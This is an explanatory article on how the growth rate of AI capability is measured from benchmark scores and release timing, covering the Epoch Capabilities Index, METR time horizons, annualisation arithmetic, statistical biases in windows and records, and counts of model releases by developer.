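# Measuring how fast AI capability grows, and how the timing of model releases affects the measurement

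## What is measured when AI progress is given as a rate

An AI model's capability is how well it does the tasks that people set it. Researchers mostly measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of questions or tasks. Scores have risen a great deal since 2023, and people who follow the field usually state the rise as a rate, such as points per year or a doubling every few months. Forecasters extend these rates forward to guess when models will reach some level of skill. Others compare rates from different periods to judge whether progress is speeding up.

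Outsiders infer any rate of AI progress from the scores of released models, because they do not see capability grow day by day. A developer trains a model over weeks or months, tests it privately and then usually releases it. The public record gains a new dated score only after the release. These scores arrive at irregular intervals, and the jumps between them vary widely in size. Some developers release small improvements often, while others wait and release something much better. A yearly figure therefore depends on which developers' models are counted and what units they are scored in, as well as on how good the models are.

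### Three curves

"AI progress" can refer to three curves. The internal curve follows the best model that a developer has trained, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. The released curve follows the best model that the developer has made available to others. The tested curve follows the best score that somebody outside the company has measured and published. The internal curve cannot lie below the released one, because it includes every model the developer has released. Developers mostly keep the size of the gap between these two curves secret.

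In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, gave a rare look at that gap when it reported on eleven weeks of work with internal data from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists three internal models (trained but not released), whose training runs ended in July, in August to September and in September to October. METR also found an unreleased model from 2022. With the newest internal models included, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, compared with 1.7 in an earlier estimate without them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

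OpenAI has since published an internal measure of how well its models predict text held back from their training. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this measure shows a further gap between the released GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. Companies volunteer such data only occasionally. In a comment quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that outsiders struggle to tell how fast AI research is going because most of it happens inside the leading companies.

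The tested curve also has gaps, and it often lags behind releases. METR posts its measurements of public models on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it says is not a complete record of the most capable ones. One evaluation takes at least a week or two, and METR skips some releases because its capacity is limited. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025 and was added to the page on 3 February 2026, eleven weeks later. In early May 2026, three recent models, including GPT-5.5, had no measurement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also evaluated public models for METR's update of 20 November. Most published growth rates therefore describe the part of the released curve that testers have measured so far.

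### Two yardsticks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from results on many benchmarks. The calculation uses only those results, not release dates. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. These values are a convention, like 0 and 100 for the freezing and boiling points of water in Celsius. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which presents the approach behind the index, instead sets zero at the difficulty of one older benchmark. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. GPT-5's score is therefore 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on one scale and 46% higher on the other, but neither percentage measures how much more capable it is, because the zero point of each scale is arbitrary.

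The ECI is designed so that differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a gain of ten points is as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that this even spacing comes from modelling assumptions. It compares the scale to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increment as the step from 85 to 100. The warning seems fair, and it applies most to comparisons between models that are far apart on the scale.

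METR's time horizon puts a model's ability in units of human working time. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then works out the length of task at which it would expect a given model to succeed half the time. A time horizon of two hours does not mean that the model works alone for two hours; models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the rough progression:

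- 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT
- 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023)
- 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024)
- 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025)
- 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026)

METR's interval for the last figure was very wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving little evidence for an upper limit. By May 2026, METR described any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it had then.

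Hours have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one time horizon is twice another. Subtracting them is less helpful. GPT-4's time horizon was three and a half minutes longer than GPT-3.5's, an eightfold increase, while Opus 4.6's was nine hours longer than GPT-5's, only a fourfold increase. Growth of this kind is easiest to state as a doubling time, the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double. In METR's original data, the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). That pace gives an annualised multiple, the factor by which the quantity would grow in a year, of about 3.3. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the 2026 version of METR's data, puts the newer pace at about 10 times a year.

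Multiples of an ECI score are meaningless, so its growth rate is given in points per year. A rate in points can still describe the same progress as a rate given as a multiple. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, so adding a fixed number of points corresponds to multiplying the time horizon by a fixed factor. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

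### The staircase and the line through it

The capability frontier is the best score that any model has reached by a given date. It stays flat until a release beats every earlier model on the measure in use, and then it jumps. Such a release is called a frontier step. The table shows the first frontier steps on the ECI, calculated from Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Gain over previous record | Days since previous record |
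|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 | 352 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 | 38 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 84 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 104 |
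| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 16 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 58 |

GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, while developers released more than fifty other models that Epoch AI has scored. Claude 3 Opus then beat it by a third of a point. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 is about nine points wide, so that improvement may not have been real. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 each raised the record by six points or more. These were early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. After GPT-5, seven more increases of at most 3.2 points each brought the record to 162.5, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. No model in the data up to mid-August passed it.

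A rate calculated from a single step between records is meaningless. When o3 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, it added 2.4 points in 16 days, a pace of 55 points a year, while the step to o3-pro gives a pace of 3 points a year. Analysts therefore fit a line through many steps and report its slope. Epoch AI's straight line through the record-setting reasoning models rises 14 points a year, and its line through the best models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises 6. Such a line can differ noticeably from the actual record at any given moment. In late February 2024, the slower line was at 129, but the record was still GPT-4's 126.

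Fitting a single straight line also assumes that the pace never changed. An analyst can instead let the line bend at a breakpoint, the date or model at which a fitted trend may change slope. The slope ratio is the growth rate after the breakpoint divided by the rate before it. Ho and colleagues used a fitting procedure to choose the breakpoint, which came out as April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 of their units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, a slope ratio of 1.95. The ratio does not depend on the scale's zero or unit, because shifting the scale leaves both slopes unchanged and stretching it multiplies both by the same factor.

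The measured rate depends on the shape of line the analyst fits. METR's estimate for Anthropic, a slope ratio of 1.9, came from scores on the company's own version of the ECI, the AECI, which rests largely on internal benchmarks. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of those scores with different lines. A line that jumps at Claude Mythos, a model from spring 2026, and then rises at 1.63 times the earlier slope also fit the points quite well. Both fits show Anthropic speeding up, but they differ on how much of the rise was a one-off, and so on what to expect next.

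### Two developers

Release cadence is the average time between new model releases. OpenAI moved its main series from GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026 in three releases, after gaps of 56, 28 and 49 days, an average of a little over six weeks. Cadence does not measure how much better each model is, so progress can be fast even when releases are infrequent.

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, both begin the year with a model that scores 150 on the ECI. Alder releases a model that scores one point higher at the end of every month. Birch releases one model a year, on 1 July, that scores twelve points higher. Both gain twelve points over the year, but an outsider who compares their scores partway through could conclude that one is progressing faster.

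Neither Alder nor Birch is faster over whole years, since both reach 162 by the end of December. Over shorter periods, the answer depends on the months chosen. From January to June Alder gains six points and Birch gains none, but from the end of June to the end of July Birch gains twelve and Alder one. The shared frontier is even more confusing, because someone who counted only new records would think that Alder had stalled after June. Alder sets every record until the end of that month, when it stands at 156, and then Birch jumps to 162. Alder keeps improving at the same pace but sets no new record until the end of the following January, when it reaches 163.

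The internal curves are harder to recover. Birch may also have improved by a point a month and kept the results to itself until July, in which case the two laboratories differ only in when they publish. Or it may have made no progress for eleven months and then had one very good idea. The released curve is the same in both cases, but the forecast probably differs, because steady progress is a better reason to expect another twelve points next year than a single lucky find.

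Real developers have sometimes looked like Alder and sometimes like Birch. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) argued that advances in 2025 were mostly incremental and that most users barely noticed them, although the best time horizon METR had measured grew fourfold in about a year. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days, down from 185 in 2024, and said the faster pace had involved no very large jumps. Then in early 2026 Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos followed two months later. Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this felt like an acceleration, but cautioned that Mythos was a single data point. The size of the jump, Todd added, might be due to an unusually large increase in training compute, the processing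 power used to make a model, which Anthropic might not be able to sustain.

An outsider comparing Alder with Birch would want to see several of Birch's jumps, which would take several years. With dated internal scores from both companies, the outsider could settle the comparison much sooner, but developers rarely publish them.

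## The arithmetic of frequent small gains and rare large ones

Alder and Birch were easy to compare because both gained twelve ECI points a year, and points add up. Gains in time horizon multiply. Suppose Alder's time horizon grows by a factor of 1.2 with each monthly release, while Birch's grows by a factor of 4 every July. Each Birch release is a much larger gain, but Alder is improving faster when both are measured over the same year, because its twelve monthly gains multiply to a factor of about 8.9.

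The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) gives most of its quarterly growth figures at annual rates so that readers can compare them with growth over whole years. In its worked example, US output after inflation rose from $10,493.1 billion to $10,597.1 billion in the last quarter of 2003, a factor of 1.0099. BEA raises that factor to the fourth power and gets 1.040, an annual rate of 4.0%. Multiplying the quarterly gain by four gives nearly the same answer, because small gains hardly compound. Alder's gains are too large for that shortcut. Adding twelve gains of 20% gives 240%, which would make the time horizon 3.4 times as long after a year, but compounding them makes it 8.9 times as long.

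### Converting a gain per release into a yearly rate

If a quantity grows by a factor g every m months, a year contains 12/m such intervals, and the annualised multiple A is

A = g^(12/m)

The exponent need not be a whole number. In an example from the Dallas Fed's *Annualizing data*, employment grows 0.92% in the first five months of a year, so the exponent is 12/5, or 2.4, and the annual rate is 2.22%. That rate is what growth over a full year would be if the five-month pace continued, not growth observed over a year. The same is true of an annualised multiple calculated from two AI models released five months apart.

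Logarithms make uneven gains easier to handle because they turn multiplication into addition. A logarithm to base 2 counts doublings. Suppose a developer releases three models in a year, with gains of 1.2, 3 and 1.1 times. Those are 0.26, 1.58 and 0.14 doublings, which add up to 1.99, so the time horizon has grown almost fourfold. The total would be the same if the releases came in a different order, and it doesn't matter that one of them accounted for most of the growth. Charts of time horizons usually have a logarithmic axis for the same reason. Steady growth is a straight line on such a chart, and the heights of the steps add up to the total rise.

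The doubling time D, in months, follows from the same logarithm:

D = m / log₂(g), and A = 2^(12/D)

A doubling time of six months therefore means growth of 4 times a year. The table applies the formulas to five release patterns.

| Gain per release | Time between releases | Doublings a year | Doubling time | Annualised multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 1 month | 3.2 | 3.8 months | 8.9× |
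| 1.5× | 3 months | 2.3 | 5.1 months | 5.1× |
| 2× | 6 months | 2.0 | 6.0 months | 4.0× |
| 4× | 12 months | 2.0 | 6.0 months | 4.0× |
| 10× | 18 months | 2.2 | 5.4 months | 4.6× |

The smallest gain per release gives the fastest growth here, and a tenfold gain every 18 months is slower than a 1.5-fold gain every quarter. The average gain per release is therefore a poor guide to pace. *On the records* (2017), which compares record-breaking in sport and other fields, uses a similar statistic, the average percentage by which each new record beats the last. It warns that this figure depends on the time scale over which records are kept.

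### The square-root rule

Suppose a developer that used to release a model every year starts releasing one every six months. To keep the same yearly pace, each release needs only the square root of the old gain, because two gains now multiply together each year. If the yearly gain was 4 times, each half-yearly release needs a gain of 2 times. Quarterly releases would need 1.41 times each, and monthly releases 1.12 times.

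Stated as percentages, those gains fall from 300% to 100%, then 41%, then 12%. Someone who judged progress by each model's improvement over the last would think it had collapsed, although the yearly pace had not changed. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* describes a milder version of this impression, arguing that progress on tests had felt slower for a while because releases were so frequent and each step was smaller, while the overall trend remained strong.

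Even a slightly shorter interval between releases can make progress look slower than it was, as OpenAI's numbered models show. Epoch AI found that GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's and that GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. But GPT-4 came out 34 months after GPT-3, as Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* points out, and GPT-5 came out only 29 months after GPT-4. The two gains work out to 3.5 times and 3.8 times a year, so the second was slightly faster, though the difference is too small to be good evidence that progress sped up. Lee's later and rounder figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5, 4 minutes and 3 hours, make the second gain 45-fold, or 4.9 times a year.

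These intervals run between release dates, so they depend partly on how long a developer waits to release a model after training it. According to Obsolete, new models after GPT-4 began to come out almost as soon as developers had trained them. Suppose a developer's internal models improve by a factor of 4 each year, but over three years the developer cuts the wait before release from twelve months to two. Its released models then gain 46 months' worth of progress in 36 months, and they appear to improve by a factor of 5.9 each year. Users do get better models faster, but the extra speed comes from shortening the wait, which cannot continue once the wait is close to zero.

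### Points, and what "twice the pace" means

Gains on the ECI add rather than compound, so a gain of p points every m months is p × 12/m points a year. If the interval halves, half the gain is enough to keep the same pace. Ho and colleagues report growth in the capability frontier the same way, estimating it at 0.55 of their units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

The ECI's zero is arbitrary, so an annualised multiple of its scores is arbitrary too. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, released 413 days later, the formula gives growth by a factor of 1.13 a year on the ECI and 1.40 a year on the scale that Ho and colleagues use. If Epoch AI had subtracted 129 from every ECI score, the factor would be nearly 15 a year.

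Percentages of correct answers have a true zero, but they also have a ceiling. If a model's score rises from 60% to 90% in a year, it has grown by a factor of 1.5, and the same growth the next year would take it to an impossible 135%. Measuring growth in percentage points is not much more reliable. Epoch AI notes that going from 90% to 95% on a test is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%.

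A rate in points can be converted to a multiple only through another quantity that has a true zero and no ceiling. Epoch AI roughly equates five points with one doubling of the time horizon, so 7 points a year is 1.4 doublings, which multiplies the time horizon by 2.6 each year. Doubling the rate to 14 points a year gives 2.8 doublings, which squares the annual multiple to about 7.

"Twice the pace" therefore means a slope ratio of 2, not that models have become twice as capable or that the annualised multiple has doubled. If time horizons were growing 4-fold a year and the pace doubled, they would grow 16-fold a year, and the doubling time would fall from six months to three. If METR's slope ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic carried over to time horizons, 4-fold annual growth would become about 14-fold.

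A faster pace also takes a while to show. On the day the pace doubles, the best model is as good as it would have been anyway. A month later, in the same example, the time horizon is 12% longer than it would have been under the old trend, a difference well within the error of most measurements. After a year, it is four times as long as it would have been under the old trend.

### Windows that catch one jump too many

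Birch's true rate of improvement is fourfold a year, with one release every July. An arbitrary 18-month window includes either one release or two. With one, the time horizon grows fourfold over the window, and the formula gives a growth rate of 2.5 times a year. With two, it grows sixteenfold, and the formula gives 6.3 times a year. Each result occurs for half of the possible starting dates, so no 18-month window gives the correct rate.

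Shorter windows distort the growth rate more. A six-month window contains a release half the time, in which case Birch seems to be growing 16-fold a year, and otherwise it seems not to be growing at all.

The error shrinks as releases become more frequent. A developer that reached the same fourfold yearly growth through monthly gains of 1.12 times would have 18 releases in any 18-month window, and the formula would return exactly 4. When releases and gains are regular, the number of releases in a window differs from the average by less than one, so the slope's error, as a share of the true slope, is always smaller than the time between releases divided by the length of the window. For yearly releases and a ten-year window, the error is below 10%, but the record of modern chatbots is much shorter than ten years.

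A window of a whole number of release intervals removes the error when releases are regular, but they seldom are. Averaging over many starting dates also works, provided the analyst averages the logarithms of the estimates. For example, the logarithms of 2.5 and 6.3 average to the logarithm of 4, which is the correct multiple. The plain average is 4.4, which is too high, and the overstatement grows as the estimates become more scattered.

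### Errors that compound, and errors that cancel

Alder's frequent releases avoid the window problem but create another, because errors in the monthly gains compound. Suppose Alder's true gain is 1.12 times a month, or 4 times a year, and an analyst takes each month's gain from Alder's own announcement. If each announcement overstates the gain by 10%, perhaps because Alder picks tests that suit the new model, the error over twelve months is 1.1 to the twelfth power, or 3.1, and the analyst reports growth of 12.6 times a year. The same 10% exaggeration in Birch's single announcement would give 4.4.

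Scoring all the models on one scale largely removes the problem. In logarithms, the gain from January to February is February's score minus January's, and the next gain is March's score minus February's. Adding the gains cancels February's score, and in a longer series it cancels every score except the first and the last. If February's model got a lucky score, its own gain looks too large and March's gain looks too small by the same amount.

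Population biologists rely on the same cancellation. Hakoyama (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk*, models the logarithm of an animal population, counted at irregular intervals, as a steady trend plus random shocks. The best estimate of the trend is the last logarithm minus the first, divided by the time between them. Counting errors do not bias this estimate, and an error in one count pushes the changes before and after it in opposite directions.

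On a common scale, errors in the scores of models in the middle of the record cancel out. But if the scale exaggerates every gain, the measured rate will still be too high, because the last score will be too high as well. The rate also depends entirely on the first and last scores. Fitting a line through all of the models reduces that dependence, but it assumes that the trend is straight.

Statisticians who measure inflation call a related problem chain drift. Ehemann, in *Chain Drift in Leading Superlative Indexes*, defines it as the gap between the growth rate calculated by linking many short periods and the rate calculated from the endpoints alone. *Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index*, a study from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes two goods with equal shares of spending whose prices alternate between $1 and $2, one doubling each period while the other halves. The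 average of 2 and ½ is 1.25, so an index that links these averages shows 25% inflation every period, even though each price returns to its starting level every two periods.

AI models could produce the same illusion. One release might double the score on a coding measure and halve it on a mathematics measure, and the next might do the reverse. Averaging the two ratios would give a gain of 25% per release. If the pattern continued for twelve monthly releases, the reported growth would be 14.6 times, even though both scores would be back at their starting values. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios avoids this, because a doubling and a halving then cancel out.

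In practice, the drift can be slight when the method is good. The Bureau's study of prices from 1999 to 2017 estimated that chain drift added only 0.11 percent to price change in its main chained index, which averages logarithms of price changes. An index that linked monthly changes with a plain weighted average drifted substantially. Ehemann, in *Evaluating and Adjusting for Chain Drift in National Economic Accounts*, likewise found that linking was mostly harmless in the US national accounts but occasionally had large effects. AI is probably a harder case than consumer prices because the set of tests in use changes much faster than a shopping basket.

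### Short intervals

BEA does not annualise its monthly figures because doing so "excessively exaggerates" the changes from month to month. In the Dallas Fed's employment example, growth of 0.15% in June and 0.22% in July becomes 1.81% and 2.67% a year, so a difference of 0.07 percentage points becomes 0.86. BEA also leaves corporate profits at quarterly rates, because profits are so volatile that annual rates would be misleading.

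The size of the problem follows from the errors in the two scores. Suppose each score has a typical error (a standard error) of s, and the two errors are independent. Variances add, so the difference between the scores has a variance of 2s² and a typical error of √2 × s. Dividing by the time between the models, t, measured in years, gives

error in the annual rate ≈ √2 × s / t

Hakoyama's model contains the same 2s², as the amount that counting errors add to the variance of each observed change.

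GPT-4's ECI score has a 90% interval about nine points wide, which corresponds to a typical error of roughly 2.7 points. The table shows how errors of that size at both ends of a period would affect a rate measured in points. The last column does the same for time horizons, assuming each is typically off by a factor of 1.2.

| Time between the two models | Typical error, ECI points a year | Typical error in the annualised multiple |
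|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 46 | a factor of 22 |
| 3 months | 15 | a factor of 2.8 |
| 1 year | 3.8 | a factor of 1.3 |
| 3 years | 1.3 | a factor of 1.1 |

The trend is about 14 points a year, so a rate calculated from two models a month apart is mostly noise, and one from models three months apart is hardly better. The models must be almost two years apart for the typical error to fall to 2 points a year. These figures somewhat overstate the error for two models that took the same tests, because the models will share some errors. If a test is easier than the scale assumes, it raises both models' scores, and that shared error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

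Even if scores were perfect, the trend would be uncertain because progress itself is uneven. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) modelled the logarithm of the cost of each of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, as a steady trend plus a random shock every year. The shocks accumulate, so each one shifts the whole later path. If the yearly shocks have a typical size K, the trend estimated from n years of data has a typical error of K/√n. Hakoyama's version for irregularly spaced observations has the same form, and the error depends only on the total time covered. If the scores are exact and the shocks are of this kind, fifty releases in two years give no better an estimate of the long-run trend than two releases over the same period.

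DNA sequencing was the fastest-improving technology in the set. Its cost fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year, with yearly shocks (0.83 in natural logarithms) almost as large as the trend (0.84). With only three years of data, the range within one standard error would be 1.4 to 3.7 times a year. With the twelve yearly changes Farmer and Lafond had, it narrows to 1.8 to 2.9. They also found that faster-improving technologies tended to have larger shocks, so AI's rate of improvement may be hard to measure too.

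Forecast errors come from future shocks and from error in the estimated trend. In the simplest version of the model, a forecast τ years ahead, based on n years of data, has an expected squared error of K² × (τ + τ²/n). With three years of data and a forecast three years ahead, the two terms are equal, so half of the expected squared error comes from error in the estimated trend. Farmer and Lafond tested this approach by making thousands of forecasts from past dates, using only the data before each date. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the theory predicted, once the model allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. This is a reason to take a long record seriously, though many of their series covered 15 to 20 years.

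### The interval that has not ended

All of these calculations need an end date. If an analyst measures Birch's growth over the 18 months ending on the day of its July release, the window includes two releases, this July's and last July's, and the estimate is 6.3 times a year. Ending the window one day earlier leaves out this July's release and lowers the estimate to 2.5 times a year. People mostly write about AI progress when a new model has just come out, so published estimates will tend to be of the higher kind.

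Starting and ending the measurement on releases fixes the problem for Birch, because the number of gains then matches the number of full years. But it ignores the time since the last release, which also contains information. The ECI record rose 12.5 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a pace of 14.9 points a year. No model had passed Fable 5 by mid-August, and measuring up to then lowers the pace to 12.2 points a year. The higher figure leaves out the weeks since Fable 5's release, while the lower one counts them as time without progress. The true pace is probably in between, and a forecaster can do little except report both figures.

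A long wait is also weaker evidence of a slowdown than it seems. If the gaps between releases alternate between two months and ten, the average gap is six months. But the long gaps take up ten of every twelve months, so someone who checks on a random date will usually land in one. The gap they land in lasts 8.7 months on average, even though nothing has slowed down.

Measuring growth up to a record score adds another bias, because luck helps decide which model holds the record. If a series of equally good models have scores that differ only through measurement error, the first is a record by default, the second beats it half the time, and the third has a one-in-three chance of being the best so far. *A record-driven growth process* (2008) gives the general rule that the i-th score is a record with probability 1/i, whatever the distribution of the scores. Fifty such models would set 4.5 records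 on average, so the frontier would rise in several steps without any improvement in the models.

New records become rarer over time in that example, which might reveal the illusion. But the number of models that developers release has not stayed constant. *Records in a changing world* reports that the rate of new records eventually becomes constant when the number of candidates grows exponentially. If the number of equally good models doubled every year, new records would keep coming in about half of all years.

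With typical errors of 2.7 points, the top scorer among fifty equally good models would score about 6 points too high, which is nearly half a year's progress on the ECI. The real bias is smaller, because most models are too far below the frontier to set a record by luck alone. Much of the bias also cancels in a growth rate, because luck inflated the record at the start of the period too. If ten models were in contention at the start and fifty were two years later, luck would add about 1 point a year to the measured pace. Retesting the record holders on new questions would remove most of that, because their earlier luck would not carry over to the new scores.

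## What counts of releases show

Counting releases is the simplest way to look for a change of pace, because it requires only release dates. Published counts all show that developers released far more models in 2025 than in 2023, but they give conflicting results for 2026.

Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship models from seven developers: 8 in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 more by mid-July 2026. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days to 8. As Segreto points out, much of that fall comes from new competitors, since seven developers that each release a model every 56 days together release one every 8 days. But gaps also shortened within companies. Anthropic's average fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same years.

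Broader counts show less change in 2026. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report, lists 223 releases from ten developers since 2018, with 84 in 2025 and 55 in the first seven months of 2026. The 2026 pace is equivalent to 94 a year, only 12% above 2025. The report also lists 27 models that took the lead on benchmarks, but these come from a different website with its own index, so they shouldn't be read as a share of the 223 releases. Tunguz's *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (2026) found no trend between November 2025 and August 2026, with major developers releasing about 20 models a month.

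The table below gives a recount based on Epoch AI's table of ECI scores. The first figure in each cell is the number of models in Epoch AI's table, and the second is the number of days on which the developer released at least one of them.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 / 3 | 10 / 8 | 17 / 10 | 11 / 6 |
| Anthropic | 3 / 3 | 6 / 4 | 7 / 6 | 7 / 7 |
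| Google | 4 / 2 | 9 / 6 | 13 / 12 | 7 / 6 |
| ECI records, all developers | 1 | 6 | 7 | 4 |

Counting release days is fairer, because a model released in three sizes on one day counts only once. Anthropic's average gap between release days fell from 61 days in 2025 to 32 in 2026, close to Segreto's figures. OpenAI's stayed at about 37 days, and Google's lengthened from 30 days to about 37. Anthropic's releases therefore became more frequent under both counting rules, while OpenAI's speedup seems to depend on counting only flagships.

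Neither list is complete. Epoch AI's table omits the first Claude model, which came out on the same day as GPT-4. Segreto lists no frontier language model from Meta after April 2025, although Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, has a higher ECI score than GPT-5.

### Releases that set a record

The three developers in the table released 25 of the scored models in 2024, 37 in 2025 and 25 in 2026 up to mid-August. Together they set every ECI record from GPT-4 onwards, but the number of records hardly rose, with six in 2024, seven in 2025 and four by mid-August 2026. Most of the extra releases were cheaper models or did not beat the best model already available.

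Epoch AI also tracks records separately for models with and without reasoning. The ten record-setters without reasoning were 80 days apart on average, and the thirteen with reasoning were 53 days apart. The 80-day average is longer only because it includes the 352 days that GPT-4 spent at the top. Without that gap, it falls to 46 days, so records did not come more often in the reasoning era. The gains were larger, however, averaging 2.2 points per record, compared with 1.3 before.

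Another way to measure turnover is to time how long each model stays in the lead. In a separate study of ECI leads, Epoch AI found that the median leading model since GPT-4 had held the lead for about seven weeks. On LMArena, a public leaderboard, the average is about 35 days, according to AIgazine's *AI models are losing their crown after just 35 days*. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets Epoch AI's result as a sign of much fiercer competition, which seems right. Short leads show that several developers are close in capability, but leads would be short even if all of those developers were improving slowly.

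Counts of records are also fragile because the margins are small. Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds tests, and it counts any lead as a record. In its June 2026 calculation, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, but by September Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead. That is the only ECI record since June 2024 for Anthropic, the developer whose release cadence rose most clearly. Records also depend on the index. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro topped the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, but on the ECI it was 1.6 points below a model that OpenAI had released two weeks earlier.

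### Mollick's argument about self-improvement

In June 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, argued that faster releases could be an early sign of AI helping to improve itself. Mollick (2026) reasoned that if AI can speed up AI development even in a very limited way, developers with that ability should start shipping models and products faster. He thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at any other developer, including those that had seemed to be catching up in 2025. This contrast matters because a cause that affected the whole industry should have sped up every developer.

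SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested the claim a day later. It counted six major releases from Anthropic in the four quarters to June 2026, five from OpenAI, four from Google, two from DeepSeek and none from Meta, and judged that only Anthropic and OpenAI were accelerating. It also described how the effect might work, with each model shortening the work on its successor but not changing itself. Engineers at Anthropic use Claude Code, the company's coding tool, to write software for training and testing the next Claude, and OpenAI uses its own tool, Codex, in the same way.

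SwiftAlerts acknowledged that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same pattern. The counts are also very small. If releases came at random times, a developer that averaged five a year would often have three or seven, so the difference between Anthropic's six and Google's four could easily be due to chance. The result also depends on which releases count as major. SwiftAlerts counted 11 OpenAI releases from 2023 to June 2026, while Epoch AI's table has 39 models from the same period.

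A better test also measures the gain from each release. Segreto argues that progress is compounding only if the gaps between releases shrink while the gain per release holds steady. The table below applies this test to each developer's best ECI score, using Epoch AI's data.

| Developer | Period | Times it beat its own best | Average gap | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2024 to February 2025 | 3 | 120 days | 5.1 |
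| Anthropic | February 2025 to February 2026 | 5 | 69 days | 2.6 |
| Anthropic | February to June 2026 | 3 | 41 days | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | December 2024 to December 2025 | 5 | 72 days | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 to April 2026 | 3 | 44 days | 2.2 |

From the first year to the second, the time between Anthropic's releases and the gain per release both fell by nearly half, so Anthropic was releasing more often without improving faster. In 2026 the time between releases fell again at both companies while the gain per release stayed roughly the same, as we would expect from Mollick's argument. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose from about 14 points a year to 22.

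The evidence for that rise is weak, though. It covers only four months, and errors in the first and last scores alone give the figure of 22 points a year a typical error of about 6 points. The period also ends on a record, and neither company had beaten its own best again by 13 August. Measuring up to that date lowers Anthropic's pace to 14.5 points a year and OpenAI's from 18 to 10. Public scores up to August are therefore consistent with either a real acceleration or none, and they leave out any better models that the companies were holding back.

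Mollick considered capability as well as the number of releases. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic and OpenAI Accelerate Breakthrough Model Gains* (2026), a timeline Mollick shared in May included only models that scored at least three points above their predecessors on Artificial Analysis's index. In *The twilight of the chatbots*, an essay from the end of June on One Useful Thing, Mollick wrote that both releases and capability gains were accelerating, citing tests of how much human work a model can do.

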